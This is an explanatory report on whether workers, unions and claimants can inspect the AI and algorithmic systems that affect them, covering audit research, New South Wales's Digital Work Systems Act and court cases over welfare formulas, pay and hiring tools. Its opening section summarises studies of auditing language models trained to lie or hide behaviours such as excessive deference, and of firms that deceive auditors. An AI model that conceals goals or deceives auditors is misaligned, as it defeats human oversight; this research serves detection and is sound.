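In one task, an auditor had to estimate how differently a system treated two groups. The researchers built 1,650 small decision-making systems with known differences in how they treated two groups. Letting the auditor see inside a system reduced its average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points if the auditor was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is a difference in average outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

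Another task was to detect when the firm under audit cheated by reporting the system's answer to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored auditors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors that saw only the system's decisions scored about 0.5, however many queries they made. Access to the raw score behind each decision added 0.08 on average, and access to the internal layers added roughly another 0.11. Even auditors with full access were therefore far from reliable on average.

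The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no access to the models' internals, and 0.92 with only 100 conversations and access to one internal layer. But their average score fell to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not seen in training, even with full access and the most data.

Other experiments on concealed behaviour have had mixed results on whether looking inside a model helps. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query it did not. *AuditBench* (2026) used 56 language models that researchers had trained to hide behaviours such as excessive deference to users. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. Looking inside sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools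 that generated varied questions. Agents like this could also let a union run tests that it lacks the staff to design.

Settings, logs and testing will probably reveal most of what an inspector needs to know about excessive pace, surveillance and discrimination at work. The case for looking deeper into the system is strongest for rare but dangerous advice and for firms that falsify what they show. Affected people can also check for falsification using their own copies of schedules and payslips, which outside auditors usually lack. If an employer altered 5% of the entries in a log, comparing 60 randomly chosen entries with workers' own records would expose at least one alteration with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

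### Why one person's data is not enough

Suppose a union suspects that scheduling software cancels 14% of older workers' shifts and 10% of younger workers' shifts. A difference of four percentage points can easily arise by chance in a small sample. If the union takes one shift from each worker, the number of workers it needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

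Here p₁ and p₂ are the two cancellation rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (its "power"). The part in square brackets reflects how much the rates vary by chance. With rates of 0.14 and 0.10, n = 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0016, or about 1,030 workers in each group.

No single worker could discover this. A worker with 50 shifts would expect to lose five at the lower rate and seven at the higher one, but even at the lower rate would lose seven or more about 23% of the time. A depot with 300 workers in each group would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the difference. If older workers were a fifth of the workforce, the union would need data on about 700 of them and 2,800 younger colleagues.

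Pooled logs help because they contain many shifts for each worker, but one person's shifts tend to resemble each other, which reduces the gain. The usual correction multiplies the required number of shifts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of shifts per worker and ρ measures the resemblance, from 0 for none to 1 for identical. With 20 shifts per worker, the union would need about 100 workers in each group if ρ were 0.05, and about 250 if ρ were 0.2.

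Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, found similar problems when they simulated audits using real parole and health insurance records. Audits became unreliable with fewer than about 1,000 records. In the parole case, the true difference between racial groups was seven percentage points, but audits identified the wrong group as disadvantaged in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and a quarter of samples of 500.

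A single missing input, if important, could mislead auditors who had to run the records through the model themselves. Synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones, understated the disparities, and one method of generating it made heavily biased systems look fair. However, Zaccour and colleagues also found that totals of right and wrong decisions for each group usually gave accurate results. A union could therefore detect some discrimination without seeing individual records.

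Even a statistically convincing difference would not prove that the software was at fault. Older workers might choose more Monday shifts, which the warehouse cancels whenever orders are low. The inspector would need to compare people at the same site on similar shifts, and each restriction leaves fewer shifts to compare.

### What the employer cannot show

A firm that deploys another company's AI model typically has usage logs, its standing instructions to the model, records of the system's actions and its own configuration. It lacks the model's weights and training data, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). A right to inspect that binds only the deployer therefore covers roughly the first three rows of the table and perhaps some testing. The developer may have built its product on a third company's language model. If so, it cannot open that model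 for inspection either.

SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that permit holders in New South Wales could already inspect software under their power to inspect work systems. The state's law also gives them a new power to require reasonable assistance, which cannot start until at least a month after SafeWork NSW publishes guidelines. In *NSW becomes first Australian state to regulate digital safety risks*, Pinsent Masons expects this assistance to include system data, explanations of the system's logic and demonstrations of how it allocates work.

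The business that uses the system has the duty to assist, but an employer cannot explain logic that its supplier never disclosed. The law firm Holding Redlich expects businesses to rely on suppliers when assessing the risks of their systems. Permit holders' existing power to see documents held by third parties might cover a supplier's test reports, if the reports were directly relevant to the suspected breach. It would not give the union a copy of the model to test.

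Employers could close part of the gap when they buy software by insisting that the supplier keep logs, share evaluation results and provide a test copy. Lander & Rogers' *NSW’s new digital work systems laws* (2026) advises businesses that they may have to update their procurement and record-keeping. A large employer can probably get these terms, but a small one may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

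Legislators could instead give people a right of inspection against the developer. That would be more efficient where many employers use the same faulty product, because one inspection could help all their workers. It would also go well beyond what professional auditors can currently demand. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers still decide whether outsiders get access to the most advanced AI systems, and that access beyond black-box testing is highly limited.

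The developer's help matters more for some harms than others. If the employer set the target of 120 items an hour, the union can establish the fault without the developer. If the software underestimates how long heavy items take to move, the employer may be unable to explain why, but workers could still time the work and show that the estimates are wrong.

### Systems that change between visits

Software can change overnight without anyone entering the building, whereas somebody has to remove a machine guard by hand, and people working nearby will probably notice. The deployer may edit a target, the developer may update the model, or the system may retrain itself on recent data. FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace* reports guidance from Safe Work Australia, the national policy body, that changing an existing AI system may introduce or change safety risks.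 An inspector's findings from March may therefore be of little use in judging the system that people work under in June.

Under the New South Wales law, a permit holder must give between 48 hours and 14 days' notice before entering to use the new power, according to SafeWork NSW. This notice makes the problem worse, because an employer could lower the pace target before the entry and raise it again afterwards. Changing the target would take seconds, whereas tidying a factory before an inspection takes labour and leaves witnesses.

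Version records would solve much of this. The deployer would keep a dated list of every change to the model, its instructions and its settings, including who made the change and why. Each logged decision would include the number of the version that produced it. An inspector could then see, for example, that the target fell two days before the visit, or that complaints began the week after an update.

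The records would also make discrimination easier to detect. Suppose the software cancelled 10% of shifts for both older and younger workers until an update halfway through the year, then cancelled 18% for older workers and still 10% for younger ones. Over the whole year, the averages would be 14% for older workers and 10% for younger ones, as in the earlier example. A union that knew the date of the update could examine only the shifts after it. If it took one shift from each worker, it would need about 290 workers in each group instead of 1,030.

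A deployer's list of versions will be incomplete if the developer hosts the model and updates it without telling the deployer. To test the version that caused a particular harm, an inspector also needs the developer to have kept a working copy.

### Which lessons from physical safety apply

People who know the work can use much of that knowledge to inspect an AI system. The picker with the stopwatch can recognise an impossible target without training in machine learning. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, a professional body that opposed the New South Wales duty, argued that fatigue is the same risk whether a person or a machine designs the task. Pinsent Masons reports this as an objection to the law, but it is also a reason to think that experienced safety representatives can recognise some of the harm that software causes, even if they cannot trace its source.

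People who live or work under an AI system are also there between inspections, as factory workers are, and can notice when something changes. This may be more useful with AI than in a factory because software is so easy to change. If workers notice that the pace rose on a particular Tuesday, an inspector can look up that date in the version records. But this only works if people compare their experiences. Warehouse colleagues can do so at lunch, while delivery riders or benefit claimants may never meet.

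Hazards in software are mostly harder to see than physical ones. Walking through the building and talking privately with staff may raise a suspicion about software, but rarely establishes what it did to a whole group. A right to inspect modelled on the right to enter premises would therefore be weak unless it also covered records and let the holder bring someone who can analyse them. Government inspectors need that expertise too, because permit holders cannot order a remedy themselves. Holding Redlich notes that SafeWork NSW has committed to hiring about 20 specialists in psychological hazards at work, whose focus will include digital systems.

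There are also no settled standards for judging the software. An inspector can check a machine guard against a detailed technical rule, but the New South Wales law refers to "excessive or unreasonable" workloads, performance metrics and surveillance, terms that Pinsent Masons considers broad and ambiguous. A union could prove that the software cancels 14% of one group's shifts and 10% of another's, and still not know whether the employer had broken safety law. Until regulators or courts settle such questions, many software inspections will probably end in negotiation even when the facts are clear.

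## AI and software faults found by the people affected

The New South Wales power is too new to judge, so the direct evidence comes from people who examined software by testing products that anyone could use, asking for their personal data, or suing. Some of the software was a fairly simple formula rather than AI, but the people it affected had the same trouble getting to see it.

### Chatbots' answers about voting

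Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, asked seven chatbots voters' questions for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The testers could only ask questions and read the answers. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the results, as reported by NPR. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one in ten.

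Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar. In an earlier test, in 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others also used developer interfaces to test five AI models, and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They conceded in the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn’t have all the answers* that these interfaces do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots. A right to test the version that voters used, with its safeguards on, would have avoided this dispute.

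Testers also could not see how many voters had received a wrong answer, because the company holds the conversations. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Applying the testers' error rate to those conversations would not give the number of misled voters, because the testers' questions may have been harder or easier than the ones people asked.

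Even so, the testing led to, or at least coincided with, some changes. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and Anthropic said it had updated Claude's default instructions on voting advice. Other organisations ran their own tests that year. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) covered six models, and States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI connected voters with authoritative election information less than half of the time. None of these organisations needed a legal right to run their tests, so the case for an inspection right is weaker for public chatbots than for an employer's scheduling software, which outsiders cannot try.

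### Uber drivers and their own data

British data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, requests this data for drivers who authorise it to. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) pooled Uber's replies for 258 drivers, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

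The drivers were already suspicious. In 2023 Uber had introduced dynamic pricing, which lets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately, and had stopped showing drivers the fare. Some drivers asked their passengers what they had paid, and one learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned him £32. Uber later banned drivers from asking, but the data it sent in reply to the data requests included fares.

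The data supported Uber's statement that its average cut remained stable at 25%, but how the cut varied between trips changed. Uber's median cut rose to 29%, it took more than half of the fare on some trips, and it tended to take a larger share of higher fares. Before its other costs, Uber kept 38% more for each hour a driver spent on a trip than it had between 2020 and early 2022.

The measured fall in drivers' pay depended on whether waiting for a job counted as working time. The UK Supreme Court had upheld a tribunal's ruling that it does. Counting that time, average hourly pay after inflation fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Uber preferred to leave waiting out, which made the fall only 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. At a workshop with the researchers, drivers called the tribunal's version "the real line". An auditor who accepted Uber's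 definition would have missed most of the fall. This is perhaps the best example in these cases of affected people improving an examination through their knowledge of the work.

Personal data requests have limits as a way to inspect AI systems. Each driver's reply came as 40 to 45 disorganised files with no trip numbers, so the researchers had to match fares to payments by their times. For a year from February 2022, the files no longer included the fares passengers paid, which left a gap just before the change the drivers most wanted to study. The company still decides how it records the data, even when drivers have a right to a copy.

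The drivers were also volunteers, out of about 100,000 in the country, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to sign up. Binns and colleagues say that they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. The study uncovered a harm that drivers could not otherwise have measured, but lower pay is not in itself illegal, and the study does not establish whether Uber did anything wrong.

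### Disability-care formulas in Idaho and Arkansas

Around 2011, Idaho introduced a new formula for setting the home-care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Some budgets fell by as much as 42%, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a press report reproduced by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* reports that when people asked how the state had worked out their budgets, it told them the formula was a trade secret. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represented them when they sued in 2012.

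The lawsuit gave the claimants access to documents, data and sworn testimony from the officials responsible for the tool. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), this evidence showed that the state had started with 3,512 records of past participants and built the tool from 733 of them. It had discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nobody or lacked essential information, and one listed a budget of $24 million.

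State officials estimated that the tool gave between 10% and 15% of people too little, but the state had never checked the true number. It knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not. It had also abolished a procedure that let an official reconsider a budget, under which 62% of reconsidered budgets went up. The judge ruled that the tool was unconstitutional because it was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily. He ordered the state to improve it and test it regularly in cooperation with the claimants' lawyers.

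In this case, the people affected exposed serious faults that the responsible agency had not looked for, but few of them could have done so alone. Almost 39% of the programme's participants had no legal guardian, and a coordinator who worked with them testified that most of her clients could not read the notice announcing their budget. Participants could look at the booklet in which an assessor scored their abilities, but could not copy it or use it at an appeal, even though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. An individual right to see the formula would have achieved little without someone to act for the participants as a group.

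Inspection by lawsuit was also slow. The case had already lasted four years by the 2016 ruling, in which the judge awarded the claimants' lawyers $400,234 in fees, excluding work on the motions he was then deciding. The lawsuit also delayed repairs to the tool. A state manager testified that the agency had always meant to test it, but that its lawyers had advised it to stop testing or improving the tool while the case continued. An injunction protected people in the meantime and restored about $30 million of assistance a year, according to the ACLU.

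Idaho agreed to finish a fairer system by 2020, but it missed a final deadline of 2022 and still had not finished in 2024, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. The dispute over secrecy returned when the state considered a different assessment tool whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reported that a federal judge ruled this policy unconstitutional.

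Until January 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgement to decide how many hours of home care each person received, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the claimants' lawyers. The state then switched to an algorithm. The federal Medicaid agency had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information*, but this approval does not mean that the agency tested the software.

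Seven recipients sued in January 2017. Twelve days later a judge stopped the state from cutting their hours, and the state's supreme court unanimously upheld the order that November, as Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula* (2018) reported. In May 2018 the judge barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until the state adopted it properly.

Flaws in the system, including mistakes in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes, had wrongly and drastically cut some people's hours of care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*. The AI Incident Database also records reports that small changes in the inputs produced wildly different results. The claimants won in May 2018 on procedural grounds rather than because of these flaws. The judge found that the state's public notice had failed to explain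 the nature and significance of the change.

Arkansas argued that the algorithm was more objective than assessors, who might have had favourites, and that many people's hours had gone up. Recipients replied that the state had produced no figures on increases or cuts. Brant Fries, who designed the algorithm, said that the state had ignored his advice to phase in the cuts. He accepted that most people could not easily understand the system but did not see this as a problem, since his washing machine was not simple either. That comparison is less persuasive because the state's version of the software did not work, and even a well-researched formula can fail when somebody else turns it into code.

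In Arkansas, too, problems continued after the legal victory. The next system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care, according to the lawyers' later account, also titled *Medicaid Home-Based Care*. In May 2026, legal aid groups sued Nebraska over another algorithm that cuts home care, a case listed on the National Health Law Program's *Abigail Coursolle* page.

### Teachers' scores and DNA evidence

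Houston's school district could dismiss teachers for low scores that SAS, a software company, calculated from pupils' test results. SAS kept its formulas secret. When teachers sued, their union's expert had access to only limited material and could not reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the union's main claim go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to verify their scores, but he rejected its argument that using the scores was irrational. Nobody had shown that any particular score was wrong when the district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

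New York City's crime laboratory wrote a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to estimate how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA pointed to a suspect. A state commission approved it in 2010. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the source code to the defence in a gun-possession case. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped part of the DNA data from its calculation with no warning to the user. The laboratory had added this step after the commission approved the program.

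The laboratory said that the change did not materially affect results. By the time the judge made the code public in 2017, the laboratory was already using different software. Adams had found undisclosed behaviour, but people still disputed whether it had ever put an innocent person at risk of conviction. The state had given its approval before the change was made, so that approval could not have covered it.

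### Toyota's throttle software

Toyota's software is a rare example of code that both a government's experts and claimants' experts examined in depth. After drivers reported cars accelerating by themselves, the US road safety agency asked NASA in 2010 whether the electronics could be the cause. NASA engineers read the code and tested the hardware. In 2011 they reported that they had found no electronic cause for the dangerous accelerations, but that this did not prove there was none.

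Michael Barr, a software engineer working for people who were suing Toyota, then led a team that studied the code for more than a year. At a 2013 trial in Oklahoma over a fatal crash, Barr testified that one corrupted bit of memory could stop a critical task, leaving the throttle open and some safety checks disabled. He also said NASA had wrongly believed the memory had built-in protection against such errors. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

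Barr's team described a specific way for the car to fail that NASA had not identified. But they started with NASA's report and had longer to work, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether claimants are better at finding faults. They showed that the failure was possible, but not that it had caused this crash. The safety agency continued to attribute most such incidents to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. Barr's side had a financial interest in finding a defect, which gave it reason both to search harder and to overstate what it found.

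### When officials found the fault, or found none

Regulators have also found hidden problems in AI systems. Italy's data protection authority inspected Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, in 2019. In 2021 it fined the firm €2.6 million for not properly explaining to riders how it scored them and assigned their work, and for not making sure that the results were accurate and fair. In 2024 it fined the firm another €5 million, partly for passing riders' locations to other companies, even when they were not working, which riders would have had little chance of noticing from the app.

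The second inquiry followed press reports that the firm had deactivated the account of a rider who had died in a road accident, so the regulator already had some warning. The 2019 inspection is therefore better evidence that a regulator with legal powers and some technical skill can find this kind of harm without the riders' help.

Affected people can also be wrong about what they notice. In 2019 a software entrepreneur complained publicly that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit although they shared their finances. Many people concluded that the bank's algorithm discriminated against women. New York's financial regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank for explaining its decisions poorly. The complaint was still reasonable,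 because the couple could not see the data needed to check it.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. Penalties are up to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has mostly waited for complaints.

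In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit that called the scheme's first two years of enforcement ineffective. Few people had complained. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, gives the number as two. Applicants often could not tell that employers used AI if the employers did not disclose it, according to *Addressing Housing Discrimination Complaints* (2025), a newsletter from the Office of the New York State Comptroller.

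People who did suspect a problem would have had trouble reporting it. The auditors called the city's helpline posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

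Better call handling would not help job applicants who never learn that software was involved and who, like rejected borrowers, have nobody to compare their results with. The public registers of algorithms that Privacy International proposes would be open to applicants as well as employees, which would give applicants a place to start looking.

The audit also tested the department's own inspections. Department staff had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Because both looked at the same material, this is better evidence of missed faults than most of the lawsuits provide. But the auditors were also government officials, so the result supports a more competent regulator at least as much as a right for applicants to inspect. The comparison also left out employers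 that ignored the law altogether, since all 32 companies had published an audit.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. Without that research, the department cannot know whether the low number of complaints reflects compliance or ignorance.

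### How much the cases prove

Most of these cases do not show affected people finding what regulators had missed, because no regulator had examined the software closely before them.

| Case | Access | Earlier official check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting chatbots | Questions and answers | None reported | Two companies announced changes |
| Uber pay | Drivers' personal data | None reported | Pay trends documented; cause uncertain |
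| Idaho care budgets | Documents, data and testimony through a lawsuit | Agency had not tested the tool | Court ordered improvements; still unfinished in 2024 |
| Arkansas care hours | Lawsuit | Federal approval of the programme | Court barred the algorithm |
| Houston teachers' scores | Limited disclosure through a lawsuit | None reported | Settlement; accuracy never established |
| New York DNA software | Source code by court order | State approval, before the disputed change | Code made public; effect disputed |
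| Toyota throttle software | Source code through a lawsuit | NASA's examination | Jury verdict; cause disputed |

Outside officials had assessed the software first in only the last two cases, and the significance of the finding is most disputed in those two. The other cases support a more modest claim, that affected people can find problems where nobody else has looked. That could still be a large contribution, because inspectors reach so few workplaces.

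The cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Lawyers take on claims they expect to win, reporters write about faults, and nobody publishes a list of the times a union or a claimants' group examined a system and found it sound. Suppose affected people carry out 1,000 examinations, 50 of them reveal a serious fault, and the press covers 40 of those and none of the rest. Every examination in the press would have revealed a serious fault, although only 5% of all examinations did.

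Some successes are missing from the public record because companies may correct a fault quietly after a union raises it, or settle a claim on condition that nobody discusses it. Faults that people suspected but could not afford to pursue are missing too. There is no way to tell from the published cases which omissions are larger.

Lawsuits are an especially poor guide to how a routine inspection right would work. A court can act fast to stop a harm, as the Arkansas order showed, but getting access to the software usually takes much longer and requires an organisation willing to pay for lawyers and experts. People therefore sue over losses that are large and already visible. An inspection by a safety representative costs far less and doesn't require an injury first, so it might find more of the minor faults that nobody would take to court, but also raise more false alarms.

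### A study that could measure the effect

A better study would begin with a random sample of deployers, including those that nobody had complained about. Researchers would randomly assign each deployer to be inspected either by the regulator alone or by the regulator together with representatives of the affected people, who would have paid technical help. They would register every inspection before it began, so that inspections that found nothing would still be counted. Experts who did not know who had reported a fault would then decide whether it was real and how serious it was.

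The study would need about 325 deployers in each group if regulators alone found a serious fault at 25% of deployers and inspections with representatives found one at 35%. This estimate uses the same formula as the earlier one for cancelled shifts. Researchers should also record the hours and money spent on each inspection. Otherwise representatives might appear to help find faults when the extra time alone made the difference, which is also the problem with comparing Barr's team and NASA.

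At some deployers, the regulator and the representatives could instead inspect the same system separately. The overlap between their findings would give a rough estimate of how many faults both had missed. If the regulator finds *a* faults, the representatives find *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *c*. For example, if the regulator finds 30, the representatives find 40, and 12 are shared, the estimated total is 30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100. Together they would have found 58 different faults, including 28 that only the representatives found, and about 42 would remain undiscovered.

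This method, which biologists use to count animals, assumes that one side's finding a fault does not change the other side's chance of finding it. In practice some faults are easier for everyone to spot, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Researchers could check for this by planting a known number of faults in a test copy of the software, where they would harm nobody, and counting how many each side found. The planted faults could include an impossible work target or a rule that cancels one group's shifts more often.

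New South Wales could collect some of this evidence without a trial. If SafeWork NSW required permit holders to record each time they used the new power, what they asked to see and whether they found anything, it would have a record of unsuccessful inspections, which is missing everywhere else.

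## Laws that already let affected people examine AI systems

Most of the people in those cases had to sue or individually request their own data. Some laws now give workers or their representatives access to AI systems without a lawsuit. Depending on the law, an employer may only have to announce that it uses AI, or it may also have to explain a decision, pay for an expert to advise the workers, or let them examine the system. The New South Wales Act of 2026 comes closest to giving workers a right to inspect AI.

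### What the New South Wales Act allows

The New South Wales Parliament passed the Digital Work Systems Act on 12 February 2026, according to *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood, 2026), written for members of the lobby group Business NSW. The Act became law six days later and amends the state's general workplace safety law. It defines a digital work system as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform. The original bill also listed "software", but legislators removed the word because it might have covered email and messaging, according to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*. The definition is still broad, since even a spreadsheet that adds up hours follows an algorithm.

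Under the Act, a business must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its digital work systems do not put workers' health and safety at risk. If a system allocates work, the business must also consider whether this leads to unreasonable workloads, performance metrics or surveillance, or to unlawful discrimination.

These duties affect what a union can inspect, because an entry permit holder must first suspect a breach of safety law. Previously, a union that thought a roster discriminated against older workers might have struggled to explain why this was a safety matter. Under the new duty, an employer that never considered the question may be in breach for that reason alone. An official could find this out by asking how the employer had assessed the risk, without analysing any shifts.

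SafeWork NSW says permit holders could already inspect software, so the new power is to require "reasonable assistance". Without help, an official who has no password and does not know which screen holds the settings will learn little from an inspection. Assistance could mean anything from a ten-minute demonstration to a year of exported logs, and the Act leaves the details to guidelines that SafeWork NSW must write.

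Mallesons reads the Act more narrowly than the regulator does, and advises that permit holders cannot enter a workplace to inspect digital systems until guidelines cover it. The regulator's reading fits the drafting better. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), which predates the final amendments, adds the power to require help without restricting the older power to inspect. A court may still have to settle the point.

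The disagreement matters because the older power allows unannounced entry, but an official who wants assistance must give 48 hours to 14 days of notice. If SafeWork NSW is right, an official could arrive without warning, note the pace target on the screen, and come back later for a full explanation. An employer who lowered the target before the second visit would have to explain the change.

The notice period and the requirement to follow the guidelines were both last-minute changes, according to OHSRep's *NSW passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*. Entry must take place during business hours, according to L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms.

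### Refusals, fines and disputes

A business does not have to help if doing so would break a state or federal law, such as a privacy statute. A confidentiality clause in a supplier's contract is not a law, so it does not seem to excuse a refusal, but Mallesons lists contractual confidentiality as a factor that may affect how much access is reasonable.

Law firms have published different figures for the maximum fine for a company that refuses. Mallesons and Pinsent Masons both give A$66,770 for a company and A$13,310 for an individual. DLA Piper's *New South Wales government passes nation-first work health and safety obligations* gives the same figure for an individual but A$69,980 for a company. It also gives the fines as 607 penalty units for a company and 121 for an individual. A penalty unit is a fixed amount that the state uses to set fines.

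DLA Piper's own figure for individuals, A$13,310 for 121 units, works out to A$110 a unit. At that rate, 607 units come to A$66,770, which is more likely to be right than the higher figure. The eventual maximum could still be higher, because the safety statute may adjust its units for inflation. L&E Global puts the maximum fine for the most serious safety breaches at A$2,318,844.55, which is not a whole number of A$110 units.

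A large retailer could easily afford either amount, and might prefer a fine to showing a union how it sets its targets. But disputes can also go to a SafeWork NSW inspector or to the state's Industrial Relations Commission, which may deal with them as it thinks fit. An order from the commission could matter more than the fine to an employer determined to refuse.

### Why nobody has used the power yet

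By June 2026, SafeWork NSW was still preparing the guidelines, and neither the power nor the new duties on employers had taken effect. According to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, only the provisions related to developing the guidelines took effect when the Act received assent.

SafeWork NSW plans two rounds of talks with selected groups, then a four-to-six-week public consultation on a draft. Inspections with assistance can't begin until a month after the final version, so they will start at least two months after the draft is published, even if SafeWork NSW needs no time to consider the responses.

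The guidelines may be interim and may apply only to certain kinds of work or workplace. SafeWork NSW could therefore start with warehouses, for example, where excessive pace is easiest to measure, and extend the power to other workplaces once officials and employers had some experience with it. It could also leave out the workplaces where employers object most.

A state election is due in March 2027, and the opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win, according to Mallesons. If the power remains in force, the minister must review it after 12 months, and Parliament must receive a report within 18 months. The minister must consider whether the provisions have had adverse outcomes. The review may come too early to judge this, since gains in American coal mines were slow.

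### What unions and businesses argue

The NSW Government presented the new duties as a clarification. The state treasurer told Parliament that the bill was designed to "put beyond doubt" that safety law covers algorithms and online platforms. The government also described the bill as a response to a parliamentary committee's 2022 report on how technology affects work, including workers' psychological health. The committee had received 53 submissions and held seven public hearings.

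Unions put more weight on the inspection power. Mark Morey, the secretary of Unions NSW, called the Act a breakthrough for hundreds of thousands of workers. The Policymaker argues more cautiously that workers need to see how software allocates their work, and that a power tied to suspected safety breaches does not give unions unrestricted access to a company's technology. A Redbridge poll of 1,507 workers in the state, reported by the website Shadow AI Watch, provides some evidence of demand for such a power. Three in ten said they had to meet targets that felt unrealistic or unfair because of automated systems. A target can feel unfair without breaking safety law, so the share with grounds for an inspection is presumably smaller.

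Business groups mainly object that the power could also let officials see internal emails, payroll and personnel files. Lander & Rogers, advising employers, adds that permit holders may need little to "suspect" a breach, and that the systems may contain private information that employers must legally protect. The Act limits both risks to some extent, because the system must be relevant to the suspected breach and the employer need not break another law to give access. But rostering, pay and personnel records are often kept in the same product, so an official who properly asks to see the roster may also see the pay and personnel records. The wording of the definition will matter less than whether the guidelines let employers separate these records in advance.

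Safety professionals object for a different reason. AIHS's *Calls for NSW Government to rethink new digital safety laws for workplaces* (2026) called the bill "fundamentally flawed" because it treats technology as a unique hazard and ignores what the institute considers the root cause, poor work design. This is a reasonable criticism of the separate duty but a less convincing argument against assistance, because when software designs the work, someone has to inspect the software to find out how.

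Critics also argue that the new duty is unnecessary because the general duty already covered AI. If so, the new duty should require little extra from careful employers, and the argument between unions and business is about who checks that employers comply. Holding Redlich says SafeWork NSW will probably begin with education and improvement notices. That would leave much of the early checking to unions.

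### The review of Australia's national safety laws

Most Australian states follow a set of national model laws, and a change to those laws could spread a right like this one or replace it. Safe Work Australia began reviewing the model laws with a discussion paper in September 2025 and received 118 written responses, according to its *Best Practice Review of the model Work Health and Safety laws* (2026). Its *Model WHS Laws* reports that unions wanted stronger rights to consultation, representation and participation, while businesses wanted laws that were easy to understand. The consultation also produced calls for more attention to digital work and AI.

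The final report came out on 19 October 2026. ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) says the report recommends stronger representation and consultation rights for workers, and a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies. The strategy would address surveillance, how systems allocate work, work intensity and workers' loss of control over their work. The union federation also wants unions to be able to act against employers when a regulator will not prosecute, but its statement does not make clear whether the review recommended this.

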